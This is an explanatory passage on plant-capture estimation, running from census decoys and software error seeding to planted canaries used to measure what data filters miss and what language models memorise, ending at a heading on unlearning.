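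Good mixing requires decoys to be as easy to count as the people around them. The estimate will be too low if the decoys are easier to count and too high if they are harder. The 1990 decoys were told to stay in the open, which probably made them easier to count than some of the people they represented. *Counting the Homeless* (Hopper, 1992), an account of the New York part of the study, lists the difficulty of counting people who were sleeping out of sight as one of the problems that night.

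The decoys also must not change how the enumerators treat everyone else. This is a concern when decoys make up much of the crowd. At the Chicago sites in the table, there were 13 decoys, and the enumerators counted only 11 other people.

Martin and colleagues recommend placing decoys in proportion to the best guess of how many people each site holds. The 1990 teams generally sent more decoys to sites where they expected more people, but not systematically. The allocation matters because capture rates varied from site to site.

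The researchers classed a site as difficult if more than half of its observers reported trouble, such as blocked views, drug dealing or gunshots, or said that enumerators had skipped people or run short of time. Excluding the "maybes", the capture probability was 0.80 at easy sites and 0.56 at difficult ones. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since enumerators who skip people will also skip decoys. Difficult sites had 65% of the decoys but 85% of the people counted, so a single rate for all sites would overstate how thorough the count was.

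The method looks much better at the easy sites. Enumerators counted 246 people there, and the projection was 279 with the "maybes" and 299 without them. The observers could usually tell whether they had been caught, so the researchers' treatment of uncertain cases mattered less.

The Census Bureau paid for the observers but rejected the use of their reports to adjust the count or to judge how complete it was. Its reasons included the limited sample of sites, the observers' possible influence on the enumerators, and doubts about the observers' reports. Martin's 1992 paper took the same position. The 1997 article describes the method as more promising, but mainly for places with clear boundaries and good visibility, such as soup kitchens and shelters.

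### Places missing from the list

Even a perfect set of decoys at the listed sites could not have measured how many people were missed at places the Bureau had not listed. The capture probability describes how well enumerators counted people at the sites they visited. A person who slept elsewhere had no chance of being counted, and no decoy was there to reveal the omission. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that there was no way of knowing how well the list represented the public places where homeless people could have been found that night.

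The list was certainly incomplete. In Los Angeles, the researchers sent observers to nine extra sites because they had information that homeless people stayed there. The analysis excluded these sites because they were not part of the random sample. Some sites that were on the Bureau's lists appeared to be places where people gathered by day.

A separate evaluation suggests that the gap in Los Angeles was large. In *An Evaluation of the S-Night Street Enumeration of the Homeless*, Cousineau and Ward (1992) used observers' reports and interviews with 50 homeless people to estimate that the Bureau had missed 59% to 70% of the homeless people on the streets of downtown Los Angeles. The plant-capture projection implies that enumerators missed only 23% to 35% of the people at the sites where observers saw enumerators. Unlisted and unvisited places could explain much of the difference, though 50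 interviews are a small sample.

GAO's *1990 Census* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the results could not be used to count homeless people at any geographic level, partly because the operation had missed an unknown number of people who were hidden.

Researchers need information from outside the count to measure this gap. *Estimating numbers of unsheltered homeless people through plant-capture and postcount survey methods* (Hopper, Shinn and colleagues, 2008) combined decoys with a survey in New York. Decoys at 17 sites (29%) reported that the counters had missed them, either by not visiting the site or by not interviewing them. After the count, the team surveyed people who used services for the homeless. Of 293 who had not been in shelters during the count, 31% to 41% had been in places where counters could not have seen them.

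If those 293 people were typical, then even after decoys had fully corrected the count for visible people who were missed, it would still need to rise by 45% to 70% to include the hidden ones. Both the decoys and the survey are needed because they measure different groups of missing people.

New York City reported that its 2006 count of homeless people found 85% of the decoys, compared with 70% the year before, and that it adjusted its estimate using a formula based on the number found. According to NYC DSS's *Homeless Outreach Population Estimate 2026 Results* (2026), counters search every area where homeless people are known to stay, plus a random sample of areas in the rest of the city, from which the city extrapolates to the areas it did not search. The 2026 estimate was 4,991 people. The random sample accounts for places that no one thought to list, but the estimate still leaves out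 people whom counters can't see.

A developer who plants canaries to test a filter faces the same problem with document types. Canaries written as scientific papers would show how well the filter catches scientific papers, but not how much it misses in forum posts or computer code.

Random sampling would in principle cover the kinds of document that the developer overlooked. It is practical in New York because people are fairly easy to find. The counters found at least one person in 714 of the 1,515 areas they searched in 2026. But the hazardous documents that a filter misses may be far too rare for random sampling to be practical.

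## How wrong does the estimate go when its assumptions fail?

Plant-capture assumes that the count catches decoys and real members at the same rate, and that researchers know which decoys it caught. Nobody could check how much the failures of the 1990 street count distorted the estimates, because nobody knew the true number of people. Estimates are easier to check in software, where researchers have planted errors since the 1970s, because they sometimes know how many real errors a program or document contains.

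### Decoys that are too easy or too hard to catch

Suppose a count catches each real member with probability p_H and each decoy with probability p_R. With plenty of decoys, the estimate comes out near

H·p_H/p_R

rather than H. Decoys that are easier to catch make p_R larger than p_H, so the estimate is too low, and harder ones make it too high.

For example, suppose a collection contains 1,000 documents on a hazardous subject, and a filter catches 900 of them and misses 100. The developer knows only that it caught 900, and uses 100 planted documents to estimate the rest:

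| Planted documents caught | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 1,125 | 225 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 95 | 947 | 47 |
| 99 | 909 | 9 |

If the filter catches 95 of the planted documents, the estimated total is only 5% too low, but the estimated number missed is less than half the true figure. Planting more documents of the same kind would reduce the random error, but the estimates would still be too low.

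The method can still work if some real documents are harder to catch than others. Suppose the filter catches every document in one half of the hazardous material and 80% of those in the other half. It still catches 900 of the 1,000, and planted documents with the same mix would give the right answer on average. Two-sample capture-recapture lacks this advantage, which is why Nasr and colleagues rejected it. But to plant the same mix, the developer has to know what share of the real documents is hard to catch.

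Researchers could also correct the estimate if they knew the ratio of p_H to p_R. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) cites earlier work on software that makes this correction and performs satisfactorily when the ratio is known and constant. But measuring the ratio requires real members found independently of the count.

### Decoys that don't know whether they were caught

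In the 1990 street count, 26 of the 216 decoys answered "maybe", and the original researchers gave a range of results, with and without those 26. Wang and colleagues built a model that gives a single estimate with a margin of error.

Their model takes the "yes" and "no" answers as correct. It treats the status of the "maybes" as missing at random, which here means that a decoy's uncertainty has nothing to do with whether the count caught it. In the simplest version, the capture probability then depends only on the decoys who were sure:

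p = yes/(yes + no)

If Y is the number of people counted, including any decoys, then Y/p is an estimate of everyone present. Subtracting the R decoys leaves the real population:

H = Y/p − R

A second version uses the fact that decoys who were interviewed by enumerators could be certain they had been caught. In New York, enumerators interviewed 40 of the 94 decoys. Of the others, 19 answered "yes", 22 "no" and 13 "maybe". Of those who answered "yes" or "no", 46% said "yes", so the model in effect counts about six of the 13 "maybes" as caught, for a total of about 65 of 94 decoys, or 69%.

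Nobody can test the missing-at-random assumption with these data, because they don't show which of the "maybes" the count caught. Wang and colleagues explain that the assumption could fail if many of the unsure decoys were sleeping where enumerators could hardly see them. The count would then probably have missed most of them, and the model would overestimate the capture probability and underestimate the population.

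In the team's simulated counts with 15 decoys among 150 people, the 95% confidence interval from maximum likelihood contained the true population size only 85% of the time. A Bayesian version, which combines the data with a deliberately vague prior assumption, raised this to 97%, but its estimates were typically about 6% too high. With 100 decoys among 1,500 people, both versions' intervals contained the true size close to 95% of the time, and their estimates had almost no bias.

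These results are reassuring about small samples, but they provide little evidence about how the estimate performs when its assumptions fail, because those assumptions held in the simulations. The simulated decoys had the same capture probability as everyone else, and uncertainty was unrelated to capture.

A third version allows the capture probability to differ between easy and hard sites. This addresses one cause of unequal catchability but divides the decoys into smaller groups. In simulations with 30 decoys among 300 people, its estimates were 4% too high with maximum likelihood and 9% too high with the Bayesian method. The team recommends it only when each class of site has enough decoys. A developer who planted separate canaries for papers, forum posts and code would face the same trade-off.

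The original records of the real street count were no longer available, so the team reconstructed the data from published summaries. The Bayesian estimate for New York was 1,709 people, with a 95% interval of 1,494 to 2,056. Both this and the estimate of 70 for New Orleans are probably too low, because the model subtracts decoys that census staff had already removed. Adding the decoys back gives about 1,800 for New York and 128 for New Orleans, both within the original researchers' ranges. In New Orleans, adding them back changes the estimate by 58 people, while the treatment of the "maybes" changes it by only 14.

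In Chicago, there was too little data for the model. None of the decoys enumerators hadn't interviewed answered "yes", so maximum likelihood treats all five "maybes" as missed. The resulting estimate is 54 people, with an interval from 13 to 217.

### Planting errors in software

In 1972, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. Engineers call this method error seeding, and it uses the same arithmetic as plant-capture.

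*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, gives the example of a program with 80 errors, to which someone adds another 20. A debugger who doesn't know which are which finds 25 errors, including six planted ones. Since the debugger found 30% of the planted errors, the 19 real ones should be about 30% of the real total, which gives an estimate of 63. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and if four had been, it would have been 105. A difference of one planted error can therefore move the estimate by 20 or more, even when every error is equally easy to find.

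*Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for Mills's method, both for tests of a fixed size and for sequential tests, in which the results so far determine when to stop. Confidence limits show how much chance could have affected an estimate. But limits that assume planted and real errors are equally easy to find don't widen when the planted ones are easier to find, so a narrow interval can miss the true number of real errors.

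Seeding also has to compete with methods that need no planted errors. Lloyd and colleagues compared three designs:

- In a removal design, testers correct each fault when they find it. As faults run out, new ones turn up more slowly, and the slowdown indicates how many are left.
- In a recapture design, testers also correct each fault but leave a counter in its place, which records every later occasion when the program would have hit it.
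- In a seeding design, testers first add a known number of faults, then use either of the other methods.

The comparison of the designs' precision held the total number of detections fixed, counting a planted fault or a repeat visit the same as a new discovery. Seeding greatly improved precision when testing was brief. It brought no gain once testers had found roughly two-thirds of the faults, because the added precision only about made up for the extra detections it required.

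Under their formula for the recapture design, seeding reduces the standard error of the estimate (its typical random error) by less as testing continues. In a program with 400 real faults, planting 40 more lowers the standard error from 137 to about 100 when testing has found about 18% of the real faults, and from 24 to 22 when testing has found 63%.

This argument against planted canaries is weaker than it seems. A filter processes the whole collection whether or not it contains canaries, so catching a few hundred more documents adds almost no work. A single pass also can't support estimates of the remainder based on a slowdown in discoveries or on repeat visits. However, Lloyd and colleagues assumed that every fault, planted or real, was equally likely to be detected, so their comparison considered seeding under its most favorable conditions.

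### Inspections checked against known defects

Software teams also use capture-recapture without planting anything. Two or more inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between their lists of defects indicates how many defects they all missed.

The 1977 report points out that unequal difficulty can bias such an estimate in either direction. If some errors are harder for both readers to spot, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the readers use different techniques, and so tend to find different errors, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

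The first problem seems more important in practice. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used two experiments in which software professionals at NASA inspected requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects. These had arisen when the documents were written or had come to light later in development, and the experimenters had put them back. The team formed every possible group of two or more inspectors for each document, applied several estimators to each group's findings, and compared the results with the known totals.

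The estimates were usually too low. The table shows the median error for three of the estimators:

| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No differences between inspectors or defects | −36% | −28% |
| Some inspectors find more than others | −45% | −34% |
| Some defects are harder to find (the jackknife estimator) | −52% | −28% |

Other estimators had median errors closer to zero but sometimes gave estimates that were far too high. In one case with three inspectors, the estimate was 15 times the true number of defects. The team considered median errors above 20% too large for practical use and judged that no estimator was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommended the jackknife. They also found that allowing for differences between defects improved the estimates more than allowing for differences between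 inspectors.

The actual errors may have been somewhat larger, because the "true" total included only defects that someone had already found.

Since the bias was consistent, the team tried to correct for it. If past estimates were typically half the true number, they would double the next one. They tested this on each document in turn, using the errors on the other documents to set the correction. The median error came close to zero, but many individual results remained poor. Estimates that had been far too low often stayed too low, while those that had been about right became too high. Multiplying the estimates also increased their random variation, and with two inspectors the variance of the jackknife estimate rose by a factor of 3.7.

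Even among requirements documents from similar experiments, the errors varied too much for a single correction to work, so a correction found by calibrating canaries on a harmless subject may not work on a hazardous one.

A rough estimate can still support a good decision. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) simulated inspections and measured how often the estimate led to the right choice about whether to inspect again. Douglas Chapman's estimator, which is closely related to the add-one formula that Laska and Meisner used for decoys, performed best. It led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. A developer deciding whether to filter a collection a second time could judge an estimate in a similar way, although missing hazardous material may be much worse than making an unnecessary second pass.

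Statistical estimates also have to be judged against informed guesses. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated the share of defects they had found, with a median error of zero.

### Do artificial bugs resemble real ones?

The inspection experiments reused defects that people had made by accident. Mills's method usually needs artificial defects, and in 1984 the software engineer John Musa and colleagues objected that these are much easier to find.

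*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports a more encouraging early experiment. Researchers took 17 Pascal programs, written independently to do the same job, and made 408 versions with one planted error each. They measured how long each version ran, on average, before it failed. Planted and real errors both ranged from easy to very hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption that the two kinds are about equally difficult.

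Errors of the same type varied widely in how hard they were to detect, so matching planted errors to real ones by type would not guarantee the right mix. In a few cases, a planted error also corrected a real one. Seeding can therefore change the population it is supposed to measure, as happened with canaries in a language model in OpenAI's experiment with repeated codes.

Later studies with automatic injection tools found larger differences. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues injected more than 40,000 faults into a database system and concluded that 15% would not realistically escape testing (*Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software*, 2010). Natella and Cotroneo later studied three systems and found that up to 72% of the injected faults were unrepresentative, because the developers' routine tests consistently caught them (*On Fault Representativeness of Software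 Fault Injection*, 2013).

These researchers wanted faults like those that remain in software after testing, which is a stricter requirement than Mills's. His method estimates how many errors testing misses, so the planted errors have to resemble all the errors present before testing, including the easy ones. The 72% figure suggests that a large majority of the faults an injection tool produces can be easy, but because the requirements differ, it doesn't measure the bias in a seeding estimate.

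The most extreme result comes from fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of varied inputs to other software to make it crash. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 test programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs had known real bugs as well as planted ones:

| Program | Planted bugs found | Known real bugs found |
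| --- | --- | --- |
| File type identifier | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQL database | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| Network packet analyzer | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |

The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs (76%) and none of the 50 known real ones. From these results, plant-capture would estimate that there were no real bugs, and with so many planted bugs found, nothing would suggest the estimate was wrong.

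Bundt and colleagues suggest that the bugs' location explains much of the difference. Many injection tools run a program on a sample input, then place bugs along the path it took to ensure that each bug can be triggered. Fuzzers explore the same main path most thoroughly. The real bugs were further away from it, in code that ordinary inputs seldom reach. Newer versions of the main injection tool produced bugs that were harder to find, but still much easier than the real ones.

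When reviewers catch nearly everything, even a small difference in difficulty between decoys and real items can badly distort the estimate of what they missed. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code that describes computer chips. Each model saw real bugs, which a language model had made when writing the code, and artificial bugs in the same designs, which typically changed a single symbol. Altogether, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and nine of 504 artificial ones. With the artificial bugs as decoys, plant-capture would give an estimate of about 485 real bugs, which is only 4% too low. But it would imply that the reviewers had missed about nine real bugs instead of 28.

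This case is probably closer to filtering than the fuzzing case is, because the reviewers read text and judged whether to reject it. The artificial bugs were in the right places and the right designs, but the estimate of missed bugs was still too low by two-thirds.

Better methods of making artificial bugs may narrow the gap. *BugPilot* (2025) collected the bugs that an AI system introduced by accident when asked to add features to software. It reports that these bugs were spread across types much as real ones are, while earlier artificial bugs were concentrated in a few types. This method gives researchers less control, because adding a feature often breaks nothing. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model that learned to create bugs by reversing real bug fixes. Its bugs were more realistic than those made by a model simply asked to damage the code, and nearly as hard to solve as tasks designed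 by experts.

Realistic bugs may still be unrepresentative. A model trained on past fixes learns from bugs that somebody found, and the bugs nobody has found may be different. The same problem would arise if a developer based canaries on the hazardous documents a filter had already caught.

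## How are canaries read back from a model, and how often are they missed?

A tester has to use a trained model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns, to infer whether it learned each canary, because nobody can find the canaries by looking inside the model. Checking was easier in the 1990 street count, where most decoys could report whether an enumerator had counted them. It is easier still for a developer who plants canaries to test a filter, who can look up which ones the filter removed.

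The usual tests work well on canaries that appear dozens of times in training but do little better than guessing on canaries that appear once in a large collection.

### Ranking a random secret

The standard score for random secrets is exposure, which comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced canaries to this field. The researchers trained a small model on financial news and added the sentence "The random number is 281265017". The nine digits could have been any of a billion combinations. They computed the probability the trained model assigned to each of the billion sentences, and the planted sentence ranked highest.

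Exposure converts that rank into a score:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

For a billion strings and a rank of 1, the canary's exposure is 29.9 − 0, or about 30, the highest score possible in this test. With a rank of one million, its exposure would have been 29.9 − 19.9, or about 10.

Each additional point of exposure halves the share of strings that rank as high as the canary, so an exposure of 10 puts it in roughly the top thousandth. Because the tester picks the secret at random, a model that never saw it is equally likely to rank it anywhere. Half of all unplanted secrets therefore score 1 or less, and about one in 1,000 scores 10 or more by chance. This lets a tester work out how many false positives to expect at any threshold.

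The maximum exposure depends on the number of alternatives. In their fine-tuning study, Schwarzschild and colleagues used four-digit codes, which have 10,000 possible values and a maximum exposure of 13.3. For longer codes with almost nine trillion possible values, they compared each code with 19,999 randomly chosen others. A code that ranks first in such a sample is probably near the top of the full list, but the test can't show that it ranks first there.

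A model may rank a secret first and still never output it. In the example above, the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, although the planted number starts with 2. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next character or token, would therefore get the first digit wrong. A tester who saw only the model's answer would conclude that it hadn't learned the number. Carlini and colleagues recovered a similar nine-digit canary with a more careful search, which needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

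They also tested Smart Compose, the Google model that suggests sentence endings in emails. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times and trained the model on about a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Even 10,000 copies raised exposure only to 10, too low for the team's search to recover the canary.

### Comparing an invented fact with altered versions

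Invented facts need a different comparison, because there is no complete list of alternatives to rank. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* for copyright holders who want to show that a model was trained on their documents. They invented an Argentine dish called Heritage Pie, made with pheasant, okra and papaya, and had a language model write documents about it.

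After training a model on these documents, the team measured its loss on a statement of the facts. It then measured the loss on 1,000 altered statements, which replaced the country and ingredients with others drawn at random from lists of plausible options. A model that has learned about Heritage Pie should find the original statement easier to predict than most of the altered ones. The z-score expresses how much easier:

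z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the altered facts) / standard deviation of the losses on the altered facts

For example, if the altered facts have an average loss of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the planted fact has a loss of 2.5, then z is −2.5. The losses on the altered facts roughly follow a bell curve, so a model that had not learned the planted fact would have a z below −1.7 about 5% of the time. The researchers used −1.7 as their threshold for statistical significance.

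Most of their experiments used models with 160 million parameters and a training collection of 100 million tokens. With 256 or more documents about the pie, the z-score passed the threshold at every document length they tried. Longer documents passed it with fewer copies. The signal weakened when the team enlarged the collection, up to a billion tokens.

Estimating a share takes many readings, and each fact yields only one, so the number of documents becomes a problem. Planting 100 facts in 256 documents each, at 200 tokens per document, would take up about 5% of that 100-million-token collection.

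Cui and colleagues also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, already pretrained on 2.5 trillion tokens. After they trained it on another 100 million tokens, including 1,000 documents about the pie, the z-score was −5.4. After further training on trivia questions, the z-score was −4.6, and the model answered 76.5% of direct questions about the pie correctly. This shows that a model can retain an invented fact through later training and state it in plain words. But the team concentrated the documents in a short final stretch of training, so the result is weak evidence about facts scattered through trillions of tokens.

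### How many copies a model needs

The most thorough evidence on scattered items comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a set of models built for research on memorization. The eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (one billion and eight billion parameters), two amounts of English web text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without planted text.

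The planted text included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court cases, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched planted items, to keep the counts accurate. A model may remember a sentence simply because it is easy to predict, but with random assignment, a consistent difference between the groups must come from the number of copies.

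Items with more copies left stronger traces, and the larger models needed fewer copies. Training on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same planted items, weakened memorization on nearly every task, an effect the team calls dilution. This matches what Cui and colleagues found at a much smaller scale.

For the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues measured how well four standard tests could tell planted items from unplanted ones. The scores below give the chance that the best test in each case ranks a random planted item above a random unplanted one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

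| Copies in training | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With hundreds of single-copy items, a score of 0.57 could show that the group as a whole had affected the model. But a tester couldn't tell which items the model had learned, or how many, and plant-capture requires that number.

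Commercial models probably need even more copies. Wei and colleagues note that Llama 3, a commercial model, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as their largest run. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, describes a test closer to that scale. The developers planted book passages between one and 128 times, then gave the models the start of each passage and compared their continuations with the original. Even at 128 copies, the overlap was no greater than for passages they hadn't planted. They present this as a success in preventing word-for-word copying, so the result may reflect their precautions more than the models' size. Either way, a tester relying on this measure would have recorded every canary as missing.

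More sensitive tests can detect text that appeared only once in training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a single model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. An ordinary test based on loss found no signal from text that appeared once. A canary containing a rare token was easier to detect, and random noise added to the model's numerical representation of the text was the easiest. These methods detect that the model processed a marked text, but a model could carry such a trace without being able to answer a question about the content.

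In another of the ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to make sure the model learned some invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, they measured the probability the model assigned to the facts and adjusted how often related texts appeared afterward. At the end, the model correctly answered 25% of the questions about the facts. A model may therefore answer most questions about planted facts incorrectly, even when researchers are actively trying to teach it those facts.

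Evidence is mixed on whether canaries affect one another. Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one category of planted text, and these performed like the model trained with all the categories. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found no sign that their experiments interfered with one another. But the OpenAI team found an interaction among codes in emails, which also appeared in a model with 20 billion parameters. Canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary had four copies, and 13.3, the maximum, when some had more.

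The likely explanation is how similar the planted material was. The two pretraining studies checked for interference between different kinds of material. The OpenAI canaries, however, all had the same format, so the model could learn from the frequent ones to expect a code in that position. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behavior. A developer who plants a hundred canaries of one type would be closer to the OpenAI case.

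### Forgetting before training ends

Wei and colleagues also trained six smaller models that saw the planted text during only part of their training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memory of it, though saved copies from earlier in training show that it had learned the text and then lost it. When the text appeared only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than when the same text was spread over the whole run.

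Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, measured how fast a model forgets canaries. They trained a speech recognition model with canaries that each appeared 20 times, then removed the canaries after 50,000 steps and continued training. Average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the next 10,000 steps, which made the canaries about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, close to the score of 1 typical of a canary the model never saw.

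The researchers inserted a single batch of random canaries into a language model with 110 million parameters. Their exposure reached only about 2 and returned to 1 within 10,000 steps. In both models, canaries inserted in more copies took longer to fade.

Jagielski and colleagues count an example as forgotten when a particular test can no longer detect it, so whether an example counts as forgotten depends heavily on the test. They demonstrated this by training a small image classifier with a fixed order of examples. Someone who knew the whole training set and its order could replay the training with and without a given example and compare the results. This method identified with 97% accuracy which examples the classifier had been trained on, long after ordinary forgetting would have hidden them. Few testers could replay the training of a large language model so exactly, but a different test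 may still detect an example that one test misses.

Whether later canaries are easier to detect depends on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned the 20-billion-parameter model to classify questions from bank customers and showed it each canary eight times. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 for canaries in the first fifth of training and 13.3 for those in the last fifth. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, the order reversed, with medians of 8.8 for the early canaries and 1.3 for the late ones.

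The *Apertus* developers also saw signs that their models remembered passages from the first nine trillion tokens better than passages from the next three trillion. The evidence is slight, since none of the passages stood out from unplanted text overall, but it is another reason not to assume that the *Hubble* pattern holds for every training run. To learn how timing affects their own canaries, developers would have to test it with their own learning-rate schedule.

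### What the tester asks

A test can detect or miss the same canary depending on the prompt. The biographies in *Hubble* give nine details about each invented person, such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. When the prompt contained most of a biography, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens supplied the missing detail almost every time if the biography had appeared at least 16 times in the training data. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. It also varied by type of detail, so one correct answer doesn't show that the model learned the whole document.

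Whether a canary is detected also depends on the direction of the question. Wei and colleagues planted chats that revealed something about each user's personality. Given a username and ten descriptions, the models chose the right description about as often as chance. Given a description and ten usernames instead, they reached 34% accuracy for chats with 64 copies.

In one case, planting items made the model appear to know less about them. Researchers planted some reasoning puzzles as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on the same puzzles as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model did worse on the planted puzzles than on ones it had never seen, and its accuracy fell as the number of planted copies rose.

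Whether a model appears to have memorized a passage can also depend on the measure. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages planted four times than on unplanted ones, but it showed no greater tendency to reproduce planted passages exactly until there were 16 copies. The team describes its basic tests as lower bounds on what the models have memorized.

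OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments show that a canary may leave almost no trace even if the model has output it many times in training. In some runs, the model had to repeat a secret code that appeared in its input. In others, the researchers blacked out the code in the input. In later tests that didn't show the code, the 20-billion-parameter model had a median exposure below 1.2 for codes it had copied from the input 64 times. For codes that had been blacked out, exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances. The model had apparently learned to copy the visible codes instead of remembering them.

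Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with another secret in its place. They also recommend reporting exposure alongside exact recovery. They caution that other queries might recover codes that theirs did not.

Asking a model the same question many times can also reveal more of what it knows. Tests of unlearning usually rely on greedy decoding, which gives the same answer each time. In ordinary use, models typically choose each token at random according to its probability, so a less likely answer sometimes appears. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If answers are simply right or wrong, leak@k is the chance that at least one of the k answers is right.

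To estimate it, the researchers generate n answers to each question (usually 200) and count the number c that are right. Then they compute

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. If two of 200 answers are right, leak@1 is 1% and leak@128 is 87%. A greedy test would probably have recorded that fact as absent.

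The team tried this on a small model fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, before any unlearning. At the most random sampling setting tested, leak@1 was 0.29 and leak@128 was 0.89, so a single sampled answer would have missed most of the facts even though the model had been trained on all of them. At a much less random setting, repeated sampling revealed little more than a single answer did.

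### Why a canary may be missing

When a canary fails to turn up in a test, there are at least four possible reasons:

- The filter removed it before training.
- The model trained on it but never learned it.
- The model learned it and later forgot it.
- The model still knows it, but the test didn't draw it out.

A developer can check the first by searching the filtered data. Saved copies of the model from different stages of training can help distinguish the second from the third, as they did for *Hubble*. The fourth is harder to rule out, because a different prompt or more answers might still succeed where the previous test failed.

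Plant-capture depends on a known number of decoys. A developer knows how many decoy facts went into the training data, but not how many the model learned.

Suppose a developer plants 100 facts and the model learns 40 of them. Questioning the model then recovers 20 of the planted facts and 30 hazardous ones. If the developer divides the 20 recovered facts by the 100 planted, the capture probability is 20% and the estimate is 150 hazardous facts. If the developer somehow knew that the model had learned only 40 and divided by 40 instead, the capture probability would be 50% and the estimate would be 60.

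If planted and hazardous facts behave alike, 150 is a correct estimate of the number of hazardous facts in the training data, and 60 is a correct estimate of the number in the model. Residual hazardous knowledge is the number in the model, but the developer has no direct way to find the 40 needed to calculate the 60.

### False positives and unplanted controls

A model can also appear to know a canary that it never saw. Reisizadeh and colleagues included a control for this, a model trained in the same way but without the facts about the authors being tested. Its scores also rose as the number of answers increased:

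| Answers per question | Model trained on the facts | Model never trained on them | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 128 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

With 128 answers, the control model appeared to know 62% of facts it had never seen. Some of these were presumably lucky guesses, and others may have been errors by the grading software. The difference between the models stopped growing at around 32 answers, so sampling beyond that mostly added false positives.

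In one of the team's examples, a question about a news article asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, a town in Poland. The answer was 669. A model that had never trained on the article produced nonsense under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 randomly sampled answers was 669, which is easy to guess because it is close to 666. The main advantage of random secrets over invented facts is that a secret such as a random nine-digit number is hard to guess.

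Long passages can also produce false positives. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment in which models exactly completed texts that had not appeared verbatim in their training data. Their model did this for 74.4% of the test sequences. So when a model reproduces a document exactly, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the document got past a filter.

Researchers use two kinds of control to measure these errors. The one that needs fewer resources is to prepare more canaries than needed, leave some out at random, and test the model on all of them. The items with zero copies in *Hubble* are a control of this kind. Because the omitted items are chosen at random, the two groups should differ systematically only in whether the model was trained on them.

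But planted items may affect a model's performance on unplanted ones. The *Hubble* models with planted text did slightly better than those without it on some unseen trivia questions and worse on some unseen reasoning puzzles. To detect such effects, researchers need the second kind of control, a matching model trained without any canaries. They can also use it to measure how easy each item is to guess. Jagielski and colleagues used 11 such models for their speech experiments and subtracted the average loss across them before ranking the canaries. Training even one matching control for a large language model would be expensive.

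False positives distort an uncorrected count most when the model retains few of the planted facts. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 facts, and a test detects 60% of those the model knows but also reports 5% of those it doesn't. If the model knows 20 of the facts, the test will report about 12 of them and 49 of the others, for a total of 61, about three times the true number. If the model knows 500, the test will report about 325, which is far too few. The developer could estimate the 5% rate by running the test on canaries that were never planted. Measuring the 60% rate would require a set of facts the model is known to have learned.

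## What have planted items shown about unlearning?

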